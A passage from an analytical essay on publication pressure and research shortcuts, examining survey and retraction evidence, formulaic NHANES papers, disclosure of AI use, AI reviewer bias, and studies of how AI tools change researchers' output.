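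Retractions can mislead in a similar way. Suppose that 1% of papers by juniors and seniors alike are fraudulent, but investigators expose one in 20 of the junior cases and one in 40 of the senior ones. Juniors would then appear twice as likely to commit fraud. Fanelli and colleagues acknowledge in the 2015 study that early-career researchers may be less able to defend themselves against allegations. The image study is less open to this objection, so its similar result is more persuasive.

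Comparisons between countries can make pressure appear to reduce misconduct when it actually increases it. In a hypothetical example, high pressure doubles the rate of misconduct in two countries. In the country with strict oversight, the rate is 2% under low pressure and 4% under high pressure. In the country with lax oversight, the rates are 5% and 10%. If 80% of researchers in the strict country are under high pressure, its overall rate is 3.6%. If only 20% are under high pressure in the lax country, its overall rate is 6%. The country with more pressure then has less misconduct, although pressure increases misconduct in both.

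The surveys are better evidence on pressure than the country comparisons because they compare individuals. But the same person reports both the pressure and the behaviour. Someone who is unhappy at work may give gloomy answers to both questions, and someone who has taken a shortcut may blame pressure afterwards. At most about a fifth of those invited responded to each of the Dutch, Portuguese and Amsterdam surveys, and people who care about research integrity may have been more likely to respond.

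### Inexperience, supervision and power

Inexperience could plausibly explain some of the differences in the Dutch survey. Doctoral candidates were more likely to cite selectively, draw unsupported conclusions and leave out a study's flaws, all problems that a student might gradually learn to avoid. In Portugal, younger researchers also considered questionable practices less serious. People who considered them less serious admitted to more of them, and perceived seriousness was by far the strongest predictor in the study. But people may also play down a practice because they have engaged in it.

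Weak supervision is common. In the Dutch survey, 15% of researchers said they frequently supervised junior colleagues insufficiently. *Leaving academia* (Kis, Mas Tur and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 391 doctoral candidates at Eindhoven University of Technology. Of these, 19% said their supervision was insufficient, and nearly 45% said overwork was seen as normal in their research environment.

It is less clear that poor supervision explains why doctoral candidates differ from postdocs. In the Dutch survey, doctoral candidates reported more mentoring in responsible research than postdocs and assistant professors, with an average score of 4.4 compared with 3.8. Such mentoring was also only weakly associated with questionable practices.

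*The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia* (van de Schoot, Winter and colleagues, 2021) tested the influence of supervisors and colleagues more directly, in experiments that presented 765 doctoral candidates in the Netherlands and Belgium with hypothetical situations. In one, the data appeared to be fabricated, and between 6% and 13% of the candidates, depending on the sample, said they would still try to publish. Portraying the senior researcher as ethical or unethical made no detectable difference.

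In one Dutch sample, the researchers also varied how many fellow doctoral candidates or professors were said to engage in a practice. This affected the answers only for "salami slicing", splitting one study into several papers. More candidates were willing to do it if they read that it was common, especially among their peers.

These experiments are useful because each candidate read a randomly assigned description. However, the descriptions varied other people's behaviour, not how much the candidate's own career depended on a paper, so the experiments did not test publication pressure itself. Reading a sentence about an imaginary supervisor is also a weak substitute for having a real one who will write a reference letter. In written comments, a few candidates said they would publish if their supervisors approved, and another mentioned publishing pressures and the fear of ending up without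 a contract.

That fear makes it hard to separate pressure from lack of power. A professor who needs papers for a grant application may ask a student to drop an inconvenient result. The student might report little publication pressure herself but still take the shortcut because the professor is under pressure. Surveys that compare each person's pressure with that person's behaviour would miss this effect.

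In Haven and colleagues' study, perceptions of the research climate, such as departmental norms and the fairness of supervision, explained 22% of the variation in how often people saw misbehaviour. Attitudes to publishing and stress about it explained 16%. Adding these publication measures to a model that already included climate and individual characteristics raised the total only from 32% to 34%. Climate may therefore matter more than pressure. But pressure may also worsen the climate, and one of the climate measures included pressure to obtain funding, so the climate results may include some effects of pressure.

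Bad environments may also affect who stays. Kis and colleagues found that doctoral candidates who saw more questionable practices and had worse experiences with supervision thought more often about leaving academia. If the most scrupulous candidates do leave, shortcuts could become more common among those who remain, even if pressure changed nobody's behaviour.

### What would be stronger evidence?

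Researchers often blame pressure for shortcuts. In *Time, Quality, and Integrity*, an interview study, an assistant professor in the Netherlands says that needing to publish quickly enough to qualify for grants tempts people to remove an outlier or try another test. This is a believable account of how pressure could lead to shortcuts, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Cases where the rewards for publishing changed for some researchers and not for others would be more informative.

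Doctoral publication requirements are a promising case because they can make a single paper extremely valuable. *Publish and flourish* (Larivière, 2023) found across 164 Chinese universities that only papers with the student as first author count towards the degree. Sixth Tone, a news site that covers China, describes an economics student at Shanghai University whose department refused him a degree because he had published one article in a listed journal instead of the required three.

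Some universities have dropped publication requirements for PhD students. Sixth Tone's *Tsinghua University Scraps Publication Requirement for PhDs* reports that some academics praised Tsinghua's decision as bold, while others expected it to have little effect. These opinions are not evidence of the policy's effect. A proper test would compare papers by students who started just before and just after the change, ideally alongside papers from a similar university that kept its requirement. If pressure causes shortcuts, signs of selective reporting should become less common after the requirement is dropped. Students may still want papers for the job market, though, so a small effect would not prove that pressure is harmless.

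A rule with a fixed threshold allows another test. Under the requirement METU adopted in 2026, a student needs six points to defend her thesis. If the papers that bring students up to the threshold contain more errors than other papers by similar students, the requirement is a likely cause.

In 2020 China's government told universities to stop paying researchers cash rewards for individual papers. The two studies by Fanelli and colleagues suggest that misconduct should then have fallen, but retractions are a poor way to test this. Mallapaty (2024), in *China conducts first nationwide review of retractions and research misconduct*, reports more than 17,000 retractions with Chinese co-authors since 2021. Many of these papers may date from before the ban, and the national review itself could lead to more retractions by prompting universities to investigate. A better test would check images in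 papers from before and after 2020, and compare universities that had paid large rewards with those that had paid little or nothing.

Tenure changes the rewards for the same person. Output rises before tenure, which suggests that incentives affect how much people publish. But *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work* (Physics World, 2025) reports that average output settles near its peak after tenure, which would be surprising if people published only for fear of losing their jobs.

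Averages can also hide large differences between people. Inside Higher Ed describes an earlier study of nearly 2,500 computer science professors, of whom only 20% followed the average pattern of an early peak and a slow decline.

One could test whether researchers check their work less carefully before tenure by counting the results that only just reach statistical significance in the same psychologists' papers before and after tenure. An excess of such results suggests selective analysis. This comparison would be imperfect because a tenured professor's papers often have a doctoral student or postdoc as first author, so the person who analyses the data may still need the paper even if the professor's job is safe.

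Finally, rising publication counts among new hires, such as the evolutionary biologists at CNRS, don't necessarily show that the pressure itself has grown, because larger teams can lengthen publication lists without anyone doing more work. Suppose ten researchers write 20 papers in total. The average researcher has two papers if each paper has one author, but ten if each has five.

Larger teams may still make early careers harder. Andalón, de Fontenay and colleagues (2024), in *The Rise of Teamwork and Career Prospects in Academic Science*, linked US career records to data on team size. As teams in a field grew, junior scientists became less likely to win research funding or tenure than their older counterparts, and more likely to leave academia. One reason could be that a hiring committee learns less about a candidate from a paper with ten authors than from one with two, so candidates might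 need more papers to stand out. To help find out whether this added pressure also leads to shortcuts, researchers could compare the reliability of papers by new doctoral graduates in fields where teams grew quickly and fields where they did not.

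## Which uses of AI are shortcuts, and who is responsible

A postdoc who needs one more paper before her contract ends can now ask a model to do part of the work. In the ten-researcher game, a shortcut meant skipping checks in a way that harmed other people. Similarly, her use of AI is a shortcut if she skips checks that the paper's claims need and leaves other people to do them or to deal with the errors.

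How much checking a claim needs depends on the task, as the examples in Mirończuk's *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) show. If a model edits the prose, the author should compare the versions to see whether the meaning has changed. If it suggests references, she should look up each one. If it writes code, she should review and test the code and compare the results with reference data. The criterion also applies to work done by people, so a professor who publishes a research assistant's analysis without checking it takes the same shortcut.

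### Other places to draw the line

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that 70% of 5,114 journals had AI policies, which mainly require authors to disclose their use of AI. By this standard, an author does something wrong if she uses AI and hides it. Disclosure helps readers who need to know how a result was produced, for instance when a model wrote the analysis code. But as Mirończuk points out, a disclosure does not establish whether the author properly evaluated the model's output.

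One could also look at the share of the text that a model wrote, which detection software tries to estimate. The software can wrongly flag prose as machine-written when the writer's first language isn't English. Mirończuk cites a warning about a "style tax", in which researchers may simplify their grammar and flatten their prose so that it doesn't look machine-written. Even an accurate estimate would do little to help readers judge whether the results are right.

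Mirończuk prefers to ask whether the author can still understand, justify and defend each claim she contributes, and calls this ability "authorial warrant". A related worry is that researchers who delegate a task never learn to do it. In a randomised study Mirończuk cites, undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT scored lower than students who had used traditional methods when both groups were tested 45 days later. In another experiment, people who came up with their own ideas before turning to ChatGPT did best on a later task without it. We can infer little from either experiment about a postdoc who already knows her methods.

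The table shows which uses count as shortcuts under each criterion.

| Use of AI | Omitted checking | Hidden use | Mostly AI text | Lost learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language editing that the author checks | No | If she hides it | Often | Perhaps, for her English |
| Reference list that nobody checked | Yes | If she hides it | No | Yes, if she never reads the sources |
| Many formulaic papers from one dataset | Often | If she hides it | Depends on the drafting | Probably, for a beginner |
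| Agent that tries many analyses, with only the best reported | Yes | If she hides it | Not necessarily | Probably, for a beginner |
| Fully generated paper that is correct and checked | No | If she hides it | Yes | Probably, for a beginner |

An author can hide or disclose any of these uses, so the column on hidden use is the same in every row. A rule based only on disclosure therefore treats a corrected comma the same way as an invented reference.

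### Language editing and reference lists

Suppose a chemist in Poland writes a draft in English and asks a model to correct it. This is a shortcut if she doesn't compare the result with her draft, because the model may have changed "is associated with" to "reduces", leaving readers with a causal claim that her data do not support. If she does compare them, she hasn't skipped a step, even if a detector attributes most of the sentences to AI.

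Good editing can still do some harm. A Chinese physical scientist, in an interview discussed below, worried that polishing can make a poor paper look good to a reviewer who judges by the language. If so, polished prose becomes a less useful sign of quality, even if every author checks their claims. The criterion does not cover this harm, and it would be unfair to ask non-native speakers to prevent it by writing worse English than they could.

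Unchecked references are an easier case. Vainker, in *Five articles with fake references found in the British Educational Research Journal*, counted 21 fake references in one article and eight in each of two others. The University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026) reports that the education researcher Ben Williamson found several citations of a nonexistent article attributed to him.

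An author could check 40 references in two hours if each took three minutes. If she doesn't, and ten readers each spend half an hour searching for a paper that does not exist, they lose five hours in total. Disclosing that a model suggested the references would not save them that time. A criterion based on the share of AI-generated text would miss the problem, because a reference list is only a small part of a paper.

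### Hundreds of papers from one health survey

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a US survey that combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. Anyone can download the data, and free software makes them easy to analyse. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers that used NHANES to link a single factor to a health condition. Researchers published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

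Suchak and colleagues suspect that some of these papers came from AI-assisted workflows and paper mills, which sell manuscripts to researchers who need publications. They infer this from the timing and the formulaic style, but did not measure AI use. They also mention incentives in China as a possible reason, since 292 of the 316 papers from 2021 onwards had a primary author there.

The most recent NHANES data contain more than 700 variables. If a researcher tested every pair among 700 variables, she would run 244,650 tests and could expect about 12,000 statistically significant results even if none of the variables were related. She could then publish a few that sound plausible.

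Suchak and colleagues examined 28 papers that each linked depression to a measurement or behaviour, with a few overlaps between papers. Each paper reported a significant result, and none corrected for the number of tests. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 results as one family of tests and applied a standard correction. It multiplies each p-value by 28 and by about 3.93, which allows for related tests, then divides by the result's rank from strongest to weakest. The result for muscle mass ranked 15th, and its p-value rose from 0.008 to 0.059, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Only 13 of the 28 results stayed below that limit.

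The other 15 associations may still be real. But the correction may be too lenient, because it counts only tests that led to one of these papers. If researchers also tested other factors and found nothing, the number of tests was higher than 28.

These authors may not all have taken a shortcut. If 28 teams each planned one test and reported it honestly, each did the checking that seemed necessary for its own paper, and the missing correction is visible only to someone who reads the papers together. The criterion does not work well here, because the field needed a check that was no single team's job. But a team that produced several such papers, or tried many factors before choosing one, could have corrected for its own tests.

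The choice of years is a clearer problem. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, ten used only part of the available data. Two of them linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although NHANES had diabetes data from 1999 to 2020. A researcher who has already written the code can include the other years with little extra work. Leaving them out without a good reason is a shortcut. Readers cannot tell whether authors chose the years before or after seeing the results.

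Even harmless papers of this kind take up other people's time. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, mention reports that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed some journals' processes. The problem also goes beyond NHANES. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, identified nine health datasets with unusually rapid growth. Researchers published 23,005 papers using these datasets in 2025, 11,577 more than earlier trends predicted. Some of the extra papers are probably useful. Suchak and colleagues stress that they are not accusing individual authors.

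### Agents that search for a result

An agent can try many analyses for a single paper, as may have happened across the NHANES papers. Suppose a psychologist asks an agent to find an effect in her data, and it tries 20 combinations of outcomes, subgroups and control variables. The risk of a false alarm was about 23% with five unrelated outcomes, but it is 64% with 20 independent analyses and 92% with 50. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the true risks would be lower, but still far above 5%.

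If she reports only the best of the 50 analyses, she has taken a shortcut. She could avoid this by reporting all 50, correcting for the number of analyses, or testing the best one on new data. She could also make a weaker claim, which needs less checking, for example that one pattern out of 50 deserves a proper study.

She could honestly state in her paper that an AI agent ran the analyses, but this would not help readers much, because they need to know how many it ran. A detector of AI-written text would find nothing if she wrote the paper herself. She might also understand the method well and be able to defend it in an interview.

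### A generated paper that turns out to be correct

It makes more sense to judge authors by what they did before submitting a paper than by how the paper turned out. If a model produces an entire paper, from the idea to the conclusions, and the author submits it without checking, she has taken a shortcut even if every claim is true. She was lucky. Another author who does the same with 20 papers may get 15 correct ones, and readers will have to find out which ones those are.

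If she did check it thoroughly, she took no shortcut. Checking and understanding are both valuable, but neither guarantees the other. In mathematics, she could have software verify the proof without being able to follow it herself. The proof would be reliable, but she would lack authorial warrant in Mirończuk's sense, because she could not explain or defend it. Researchers also sometimes give a fluent defence of a result they never checked.

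A correct paper can also bring its author credit that she didn't earn. In Justice Everywhere's *Can Our Current Academic Model Go On in the Age of AI?*, the political theorist Alexandru Volacu argues that it is unfair if some scholars claim authorship of work that is not the product of their own minds while others do not. When candidates compete for a fixed number of posts, this credit hurts her rivals whether or not the paper is sound. The criterion concerns damage to the research record and the effort of checking, so it misses this unfairness. A hiring committee also couldn't use it to judge what a candidate can do.

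### What early-career researchers say they do

The Harbingers project has interviewed early-career researchers about publishing for a decade. *Integrity and Misconduct, Where Does Artificial Intelligence Lead?* (Nicholas, Herman and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 91 of them in seven countries. The interviewers recruited them through their own networks and publishers' mailing lists, and more than half of the participants were in Poland or China, so the paper's percentages do not describe early-career researchers in general.

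Of the 69 who answered a question about bad practice in their field, 51 knew of some. They mainly blamed haste and the large number of papers. One Spanish chemist considered 20 articles in a year impossible but said many people publish that many. When interviewers asked whether AI would lower the quality of research, 62 of the 91 said yes. The question mentioned the "rapid production of low-quality scientific articles", which may have encouraged this answer.

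Several interviewees distinguished polishing from writing. The physical scientist who worried about polished papers said that researchers can use ChatGPT to polish a paper but not to write one. A Chinese medical researcher also thought language polishing was fine, but worried about text that nobody could verify. A Malaysian life scientist had reviewed a paper that seemed to be AI-written and could not find the sources it cited. The interviewees talked more about other people's behaviour than their own, so their answers are better evidence of what researchers consider acceptable than of what they do.

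*Are AI-empowered early career researchers proving to be the harbingers of change?* (2026) covers two rounds of interviews with over 150 people. Researchers in their twenties had integrated AI further into their work than the others and seemed to use it more strategically, for efficiency and career advancement.

*Nature* published a survey of about 5,000 researchers of all ages in 2025. According to Mirończuk, more than 90% considered AI editing and translation acceptable under at least some conditions. Justice Everywhere reports that only 13% thought it appropriate to have AI write a full draft without disclosing this, and 4% said they had done so. The actual number who have may be higher, since some people will not admit it. Both approval and use fell with age, so they are probably more common among early-career researchers.

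These answers show that many researchers care about disclosure and about how much of a paper AI wrote. We can't infer how many of the 4% took shortcuts, because the answers don't show how many checked their drafts.

### Why honest authors may stay silent

Few authors disclose AI use in journal papers. He and Bu found an explicit disclosure in only 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023. Mirończuk found that the disclosure rate rose from about 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025. But even in early 2025, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) gives stigma as a possible reason. Some authors may also not know what to report. Ma, Zhang and Wisnicki (2025), in *Disclosing Generative AI Use in Digital Humanities Research*, found that digital humanists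 considered disclosure important but seldom did it, and disagreed about which uses most required it.

If disclosure carries a penalty, it can itself become a social dilemma. Suppose ten researchers compete for a fixed number of posts. A researcher who discloses loses 1 point because people trust her less, and her nine rivals split that point equally. Her disclosure also gives each of the ten researchers 0.3 points, because they now know how she produced her results. Whatever the others do, disclosing leaves her 0.7 points worse off. But if all ten disclose, the penalties cancel out and each researcher ends up 3 points better off than if none had. The dilemma depends on the size of the penalty, because with a penalty below 0.3 points she would do better by disclosing.

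Belshaw (2026), in *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles*, cites an Oxford University Press finding that almost half of authors think disclosing AI use counts against them. Even if it is mistaken, this belief can keep people from disclosing their AI use.

Experiments outside peer review partly support this. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 experiments in which people and organisations that disclosed AI use consistently lost trust. Mirończuk cites a study in which 402 members of the US public trusted a researcher who delegated work to a language model less than one who delegated it to a doctoral student. Experts may react differently. When Akpinar and colleagues showed machine-learning experts three versions of an abstract, those who knew which versions involved AI rated all three higher than those who had to guess.

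In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) tested whether a disclosure statement alone changes an AI reviewer's rating. They know of no such study of human reviewers. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and changed only the section on AI use. Six AI models rated the versions from 0 to 10.

None of the six models rated a paper significantly differently when told that its authors had used AI to help with writing, coding or research than when told that they had used no AI. The differences ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 points. Three models gave significantly lower ratings, by up to 0.48 points, when told that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. All six gave lower ratings when told that AI had done everything.

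Small differences can matter for papers near the acceptance cutoff. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which a single AI reviewer accepts the best 27.4% of papers. With the models that penalised the agent statement, adding it to one accepted paper raised that paper's chance of rejection by 8 to 18 percentage points more than reviewing it again unchanged did. However, they tested only one wording for each level of AI use, and their agent statement was blunter than most real ones.

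On this evidence, authors who disclose language editing have little to fear from AI reviewers, but those who disclose using agents may have good reason to worry. Readers most need to know about agents, so penalizing that disclosure would discourage the most useful disclosures. A reviewer might think it reasonable to trust an agent's experiments less, but Leysen and colleagues argue that she should then examine the evidence, code and data rather than lower the rating. They are right in principle, but reviewers seldom rerun analyses, and lowering a score takes much less time.

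Authors disclose more when everyone has to write a disclosure. ICLR made a section on AI use compulsory for its 2027 conference. Leysen and colleagues read 160 of these sections and found none in which the authors claimed to have used no AI. In 24, AI had done some of the research largely on its own. But some authors were vague. One wrote that AI had helped "with writing this paper", which could mean anything from correcting the grammar to helping with the research.

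### Explanation, excuse and justification

Authors who admit to a shortcut often blame the incentives. In *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you*, a blog post that predates ChatGPT, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni (2018) argues, without defending the incentives, that they do not relieve individuals of responsibility.

Yarkoni argues that blaming incentives could excuse anything. Diederik Stapel, the Dutch psychologist who confessed to fraud in 2011, also blamed the pressure to publish. Few psychologists accept this excuse from Stapel, so Yarkoni thinks they should not use it for hiding studies that failed. This argument is a little too quick, because pressure may partly excuse a small wrong without excusing a large one.

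Yarkoni also argues that shortcuts cheat the people who don't take them. This fits the contest for a fixed number of posts, where an author who improves her own chances lowers her rivals'. The gain may be small. In Yarkoni's made-up example, a student who cuts corners might raise her chance of a permanent research post from 7% to 11%, and will probably leave academia either way. But that is still an increase of more than half, which could be very tempting to someone who badly wants the job.

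Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "because of the incentives", which can be an explanation, a justification or an excuse. An explanation gives the causes of what someone did. A justification shows that the act was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. With an excuse, the act was still wrong, but the person is less to blame, perhaps because she did not know better or had little choice.

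Everett and Earp's social dilemma explains why researchers take shortcuts but does not justify taking them. In the ten-researcher game, the other nine lose more from a shortcut than the person who takes it gains, so it is hard to defend by its overall effects. Experimental History's *Incentives are for losers* criticizes talk of bad incentives for implying that people should obey them. Some people do talk this way, but Everett and Earp described the incentives to change them.

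Whether incentives excuse a shortcut depends on the case. A postdoc who could have checked her references in two hours has a poor excuse, even if her contract is about to end. A student who learned a bad method from her adviser has a better one, at least until someone explains the problem to her. One early-career researcher commented under Yarkoni's post that refusing to search the data for significant results meant trouble with the boss. That pressure is a partial excuse, and the boss deserves much of the blame. In reply to another comment, Yarkoni asked people to take "some (not all)" of the responsibility.

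### Publishers, employers and supervisors

Belshaw thinks journals put too much of the blame on authors. In an editorial about AI-assisted submissions, the editors of *Learning, Media and Technology* acknowledge the pressure to publish and report that their publisher is happy with the extra papers, but nearly all their remedies target individual authors. Belshaw calls their approach "punching down", and argues that policing authors relieves the pressure to change the incentives and that stricter rules make authors less willing to disclose AI use. These claims are plausible, but Belshaw has little data to support them.

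Brewer (2026), in *Publish or Perish in the Era of ChatGPT*, puts more of the blame on tenure committees that reward numbers and on publishers that charge authors for each article. In a survey by Cambridge University Press, 64% of respondents agreed that academic reward systems emphasise quantity over quality. Brewer also reports that the editors of *Philosophy & Public Affairs* resigned together in 2024, saying that per-article charges gave commercial publishers a reason to publish as many articles as possible. Other editors blame technology companies: Tranter, Creagh and Crawley (2026), in *Welcome to the 'Slop-verse'. AI and Writing about Law and Technology*, say they are angry that "Big Tech" has released models that are killing a form of knowledge they value.

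These views are compatible with holding authors responsible, because one party's blame does not reduce another's. An author who includes an invented reference without checking it is responsible for that reference, even if the publisher is also responsible for pressing its editors to accept more papers.

Belshaw worries that journals are most likely to blacklist early-career researchers and those from outside the English-speaking world. Editors who blacklist people for prose that sounds like AI will catch the Polish chemist who checked every sentence, whereas looking for references that do not exist will mostly catch people who did not check them.

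Shared authorship makes it harder to say who should have checked the work. Mirończuk argues that each contributor should answer for the claims in their own contribution, since few people can vouch for every part of a large collaboration. This is reasonable for specialists, but it could let a senior author off too lightly. A professor who gives a doctoral student two weeks to turn a dataset into a paper has largely decided how much the student can check. The student may therefore have a good excuse for errors in the paper that the professor probably lacks.

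## How AI changes the cost of writing and checking research

A few years ago, a student with a dataset and two weeks to write a paper would probably have missed the deadline. A language model can now draft the code and text in time, so the step the student is most likely to skip is the checking. Johnson, Simmons and Millard (2024) gave an early warning about this in *Pressure to publish introduces large-language model risks*. They argue that when jobs are insecure and committees count papers, researchers may see language models as an easy and fairly safe way to publish more. They call the danger "paper hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, or trying one analysis after another until something is significant. Statistical software made p-hacking easy for people who did not understand the methods well, and Johnson and colleagues expect language models to do the same for whole papers.

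The table shows how many papers a researcher can finish in 60 weeks if each takes ten weeks to write and ten weeks to check. It also shows how that number changes if AI speeds up the writing alone or both the writing and the checking.

| Weeks to write | Weeks to check | Papers with checks | Papers without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 30 |

Faster writing helps careful researchers, but it helps careless ones much more. Skipping the checks used to double a careless researcher's output, and now it multiplies it by six. If checking gets faster as well, skipping it goes back to only doubling her output. The argument is therefore strongest if AI speeds up writing but not checking. Johnson and colleagues had no data on how much work either takes, and they thought the technical risks would probably shrink as models improved.

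### How much more researchers publish with AI

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. They flagged a later abstract if its wording was close enough to that of the rewritten ones. They treated an author's first flagged paper as when she adopted AI, and compared her output before and after that point with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers.

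After researchers adopted AI, their output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, and 59.8% on SSRN, which mainly serves the social sciences and law. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, up to 89.3% on bioRxiv, compared with 23.7% to 46.2% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Some of the increase therefore probably comes from people who no longer spend weeks on their English. They have not skipped any checks, so it would be odd to count their extra papers as a harm caused by AI.

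The data end in June 2024, before AI agents could carry out much of an analysis. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the increase. A postdoc about to write up three projects has more reason to try a writing tool than one with nothing to write up.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a more specific problem with using the first flagged paper as the date of adoption. Suppose a detector flags 20% of papers at random. An author has a 20% chance of a flag in a month when she posts one paper, and a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) when she posts three. The month before her first flag contains no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be one when she posted fewer papers than usual. In the simplest version of their calculation, her output in that month averages 80% of its normal level. Her return to normal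 then looks like a 25% increase, even though her underlying productivity hasn't changed.

Renault and colleagues repeated the arXiv analysis with their own version of the detector and found an average increase of about 43%. When they replaced the detector with ordinary words such as "data" and "paper", they found an increase of about 45%. The original method showed an increase of about 12% even in data from before ChatGPT.

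The reply by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepts that the problem is real but argues that it explains only part of the increase. They identified AI users from papers posted in 2023, then compared the same people's output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. It had risen by 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector was, while the same comparison in older data showed almost no change. This method has no control group, so it would also pick up any general growth in preprints. A second method, which used a comparison group, gave an increase of about 7%. That is probably too low, because some of the comparison group later started using AI too. The original figures therefore look too high, but some increase seems to remain.

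*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025; updated October 2026) covers journal articles published up to the end of 2025. It identifies 53,709 social scientists whose titles and abstracts contained more AI-typical words after 2022 than before, and matches each with a similar researcher whose wording had not changed in this way. Relative to the matched group, the AI users published 19% more in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. The AI users had averaged only 0.64 articles each in 2022, so 72% more amounts to less than half an extra article a year.

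In 2025, researchers within seven years of their first publication gained more than senior researchers (82% compared with 64%). This is consistent with AI changing the payoffs most early in a career, but younger researchers may also just learn new tools faster.

The 72% could be inflated for a reason similar to the one Renault and colleagues found. An author who never used the AI-typical words before 2023 counts as an AI user if even one later abstract contains one of them, so someone with ten later papers has more chances to be counted than someone with one. Filimonovic and colleagues got 68% when they also required an author's vocabulary to have become more varied, and 52% when they looked for AI-typical words only in single-authored papers. These checks make it less likely that the whole increase is an artefact, but they do not remove the problem.

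Researchers can publish more papers without taking more shortcuts. Filimonovic and colleagues found that the average prestige of the journals rose by about 1%, and that the number of articles in the top 5% of journals grew at least as fast as the number elsewhere. If the extra papers had been obviously worse, most of them should have appeared in less prestigious journals. However, reviewers at prestigious journals also seldom rerun analyses, so these journals could still publish a paper with an unchecked result.

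Kusumegi and colleagues' original study also measured how complex each abstract was from the length of its sentences and words. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 if they showed no sign of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR showed the same reversal. Authors with weak results may have let the model write more of the paper, or reviewers may have recognised AI prose and disliked it. The result does not show that AI-assisted papers were worse on average.

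Mathematics has changed more recently. Nee and colleagues compared the number of mathematics papers on arXiv with a weighted combination of other fields that had tracked it closely until the end of 2025. From January to August 2026, the number of mathematics papers was 11.9% above this benchmark. The share of authors who posted at least five papers in the same months rose from 2.45% in 2025 to 3.80% in 2026, and the share who posted at least ten rose from 0.21% to 0.49%. They did not observe who used AI, but the timing fits the recent improvement in models' mathematical ability better than the release of ChatGPT.

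There is less evidence that publication pressure leads people to use AI. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues) estimated the share of sentences in computer science abstracts that a language model had substantially changed. By September 2024 the share was 22.9% for first authors who had posted at least three preprints as first author the year before, and 20.0% for those who had posted fewer. The gap is small, and some of the more prolific authors may have posted so much because they used AI.

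### Faster careers and narrower research

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for a conflict between individual and collective benefits, much as Everett and Earp did with replication. They trained a language model to recognise papers whose authors had used AI in their research and applied it to 41.3 million papers. According to Physics World, these papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine.

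Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.85 times as many citations, and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. But the range of topics scientists studied shrank by 4.63%, and engagement between scientists fell by 22%.

These ratios are too large to come from AI alone. Well-funded laboratories probably adopt new methods earlier and would publish more anyway. The period also includes decades of older machine-learning methods, so the figures are a poor guide to what a postdoc gains from a chatbot today.

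If the narrowing is real, it is a collective harm that involves no shortcut. Each author may have checked her work thoroughly and picked a topic where AI helps, perhaps because there is plenty of data. Whether this makes it a social dilemma depends on what the field loses. A slightly narrower range of topics could matter little compared with faster progress on the rest, or it could matter a lot if the abandoned questions were important.

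AI doesn't always narrow the range of topics that researchers study. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown increased by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins with a known structure. Many other AI methods need a lot of data to be useful, whereas AlphaFold supplied information about neglected proteins, which may be why its effect was different. Hill and Stein also found that biologists kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate. Biologists seem to use the predictions to help with experiments rather than to avoid them.

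### When written work stops showing skill

Before applying for a doctorate in economics, many students now work for a professor as research assistants, often for about two years. They accept low pay in the hope of a strong recommendation letter. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* models what happens to these "pre-docs" when AI can do much of their work.

The model divides research into routine tasks, such as cleaning data and reviewing the literature, and novel ones, such as forming a hypothesis. The professor cannot see how able a research assistant is or how hard she works, and has to infer both from her work. An assistant who understands little can use AI to hand in a polished literature review, which is termed "effort laundering" in the model.

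An example with invented numbers shows how AI could make a literature review a weaker sign of its author's ability. Suppose that half of all assistants are able and hard-working. Without AI, 80% of them write a good review, compared with 20% of the others. A professor who receives a good review can then be 80% sure that its author is able and hard-working. With AI, the shares might rise to 95% and 85%. The professor could then be only 53% sure, barely more than the 50% chance before reading the review.

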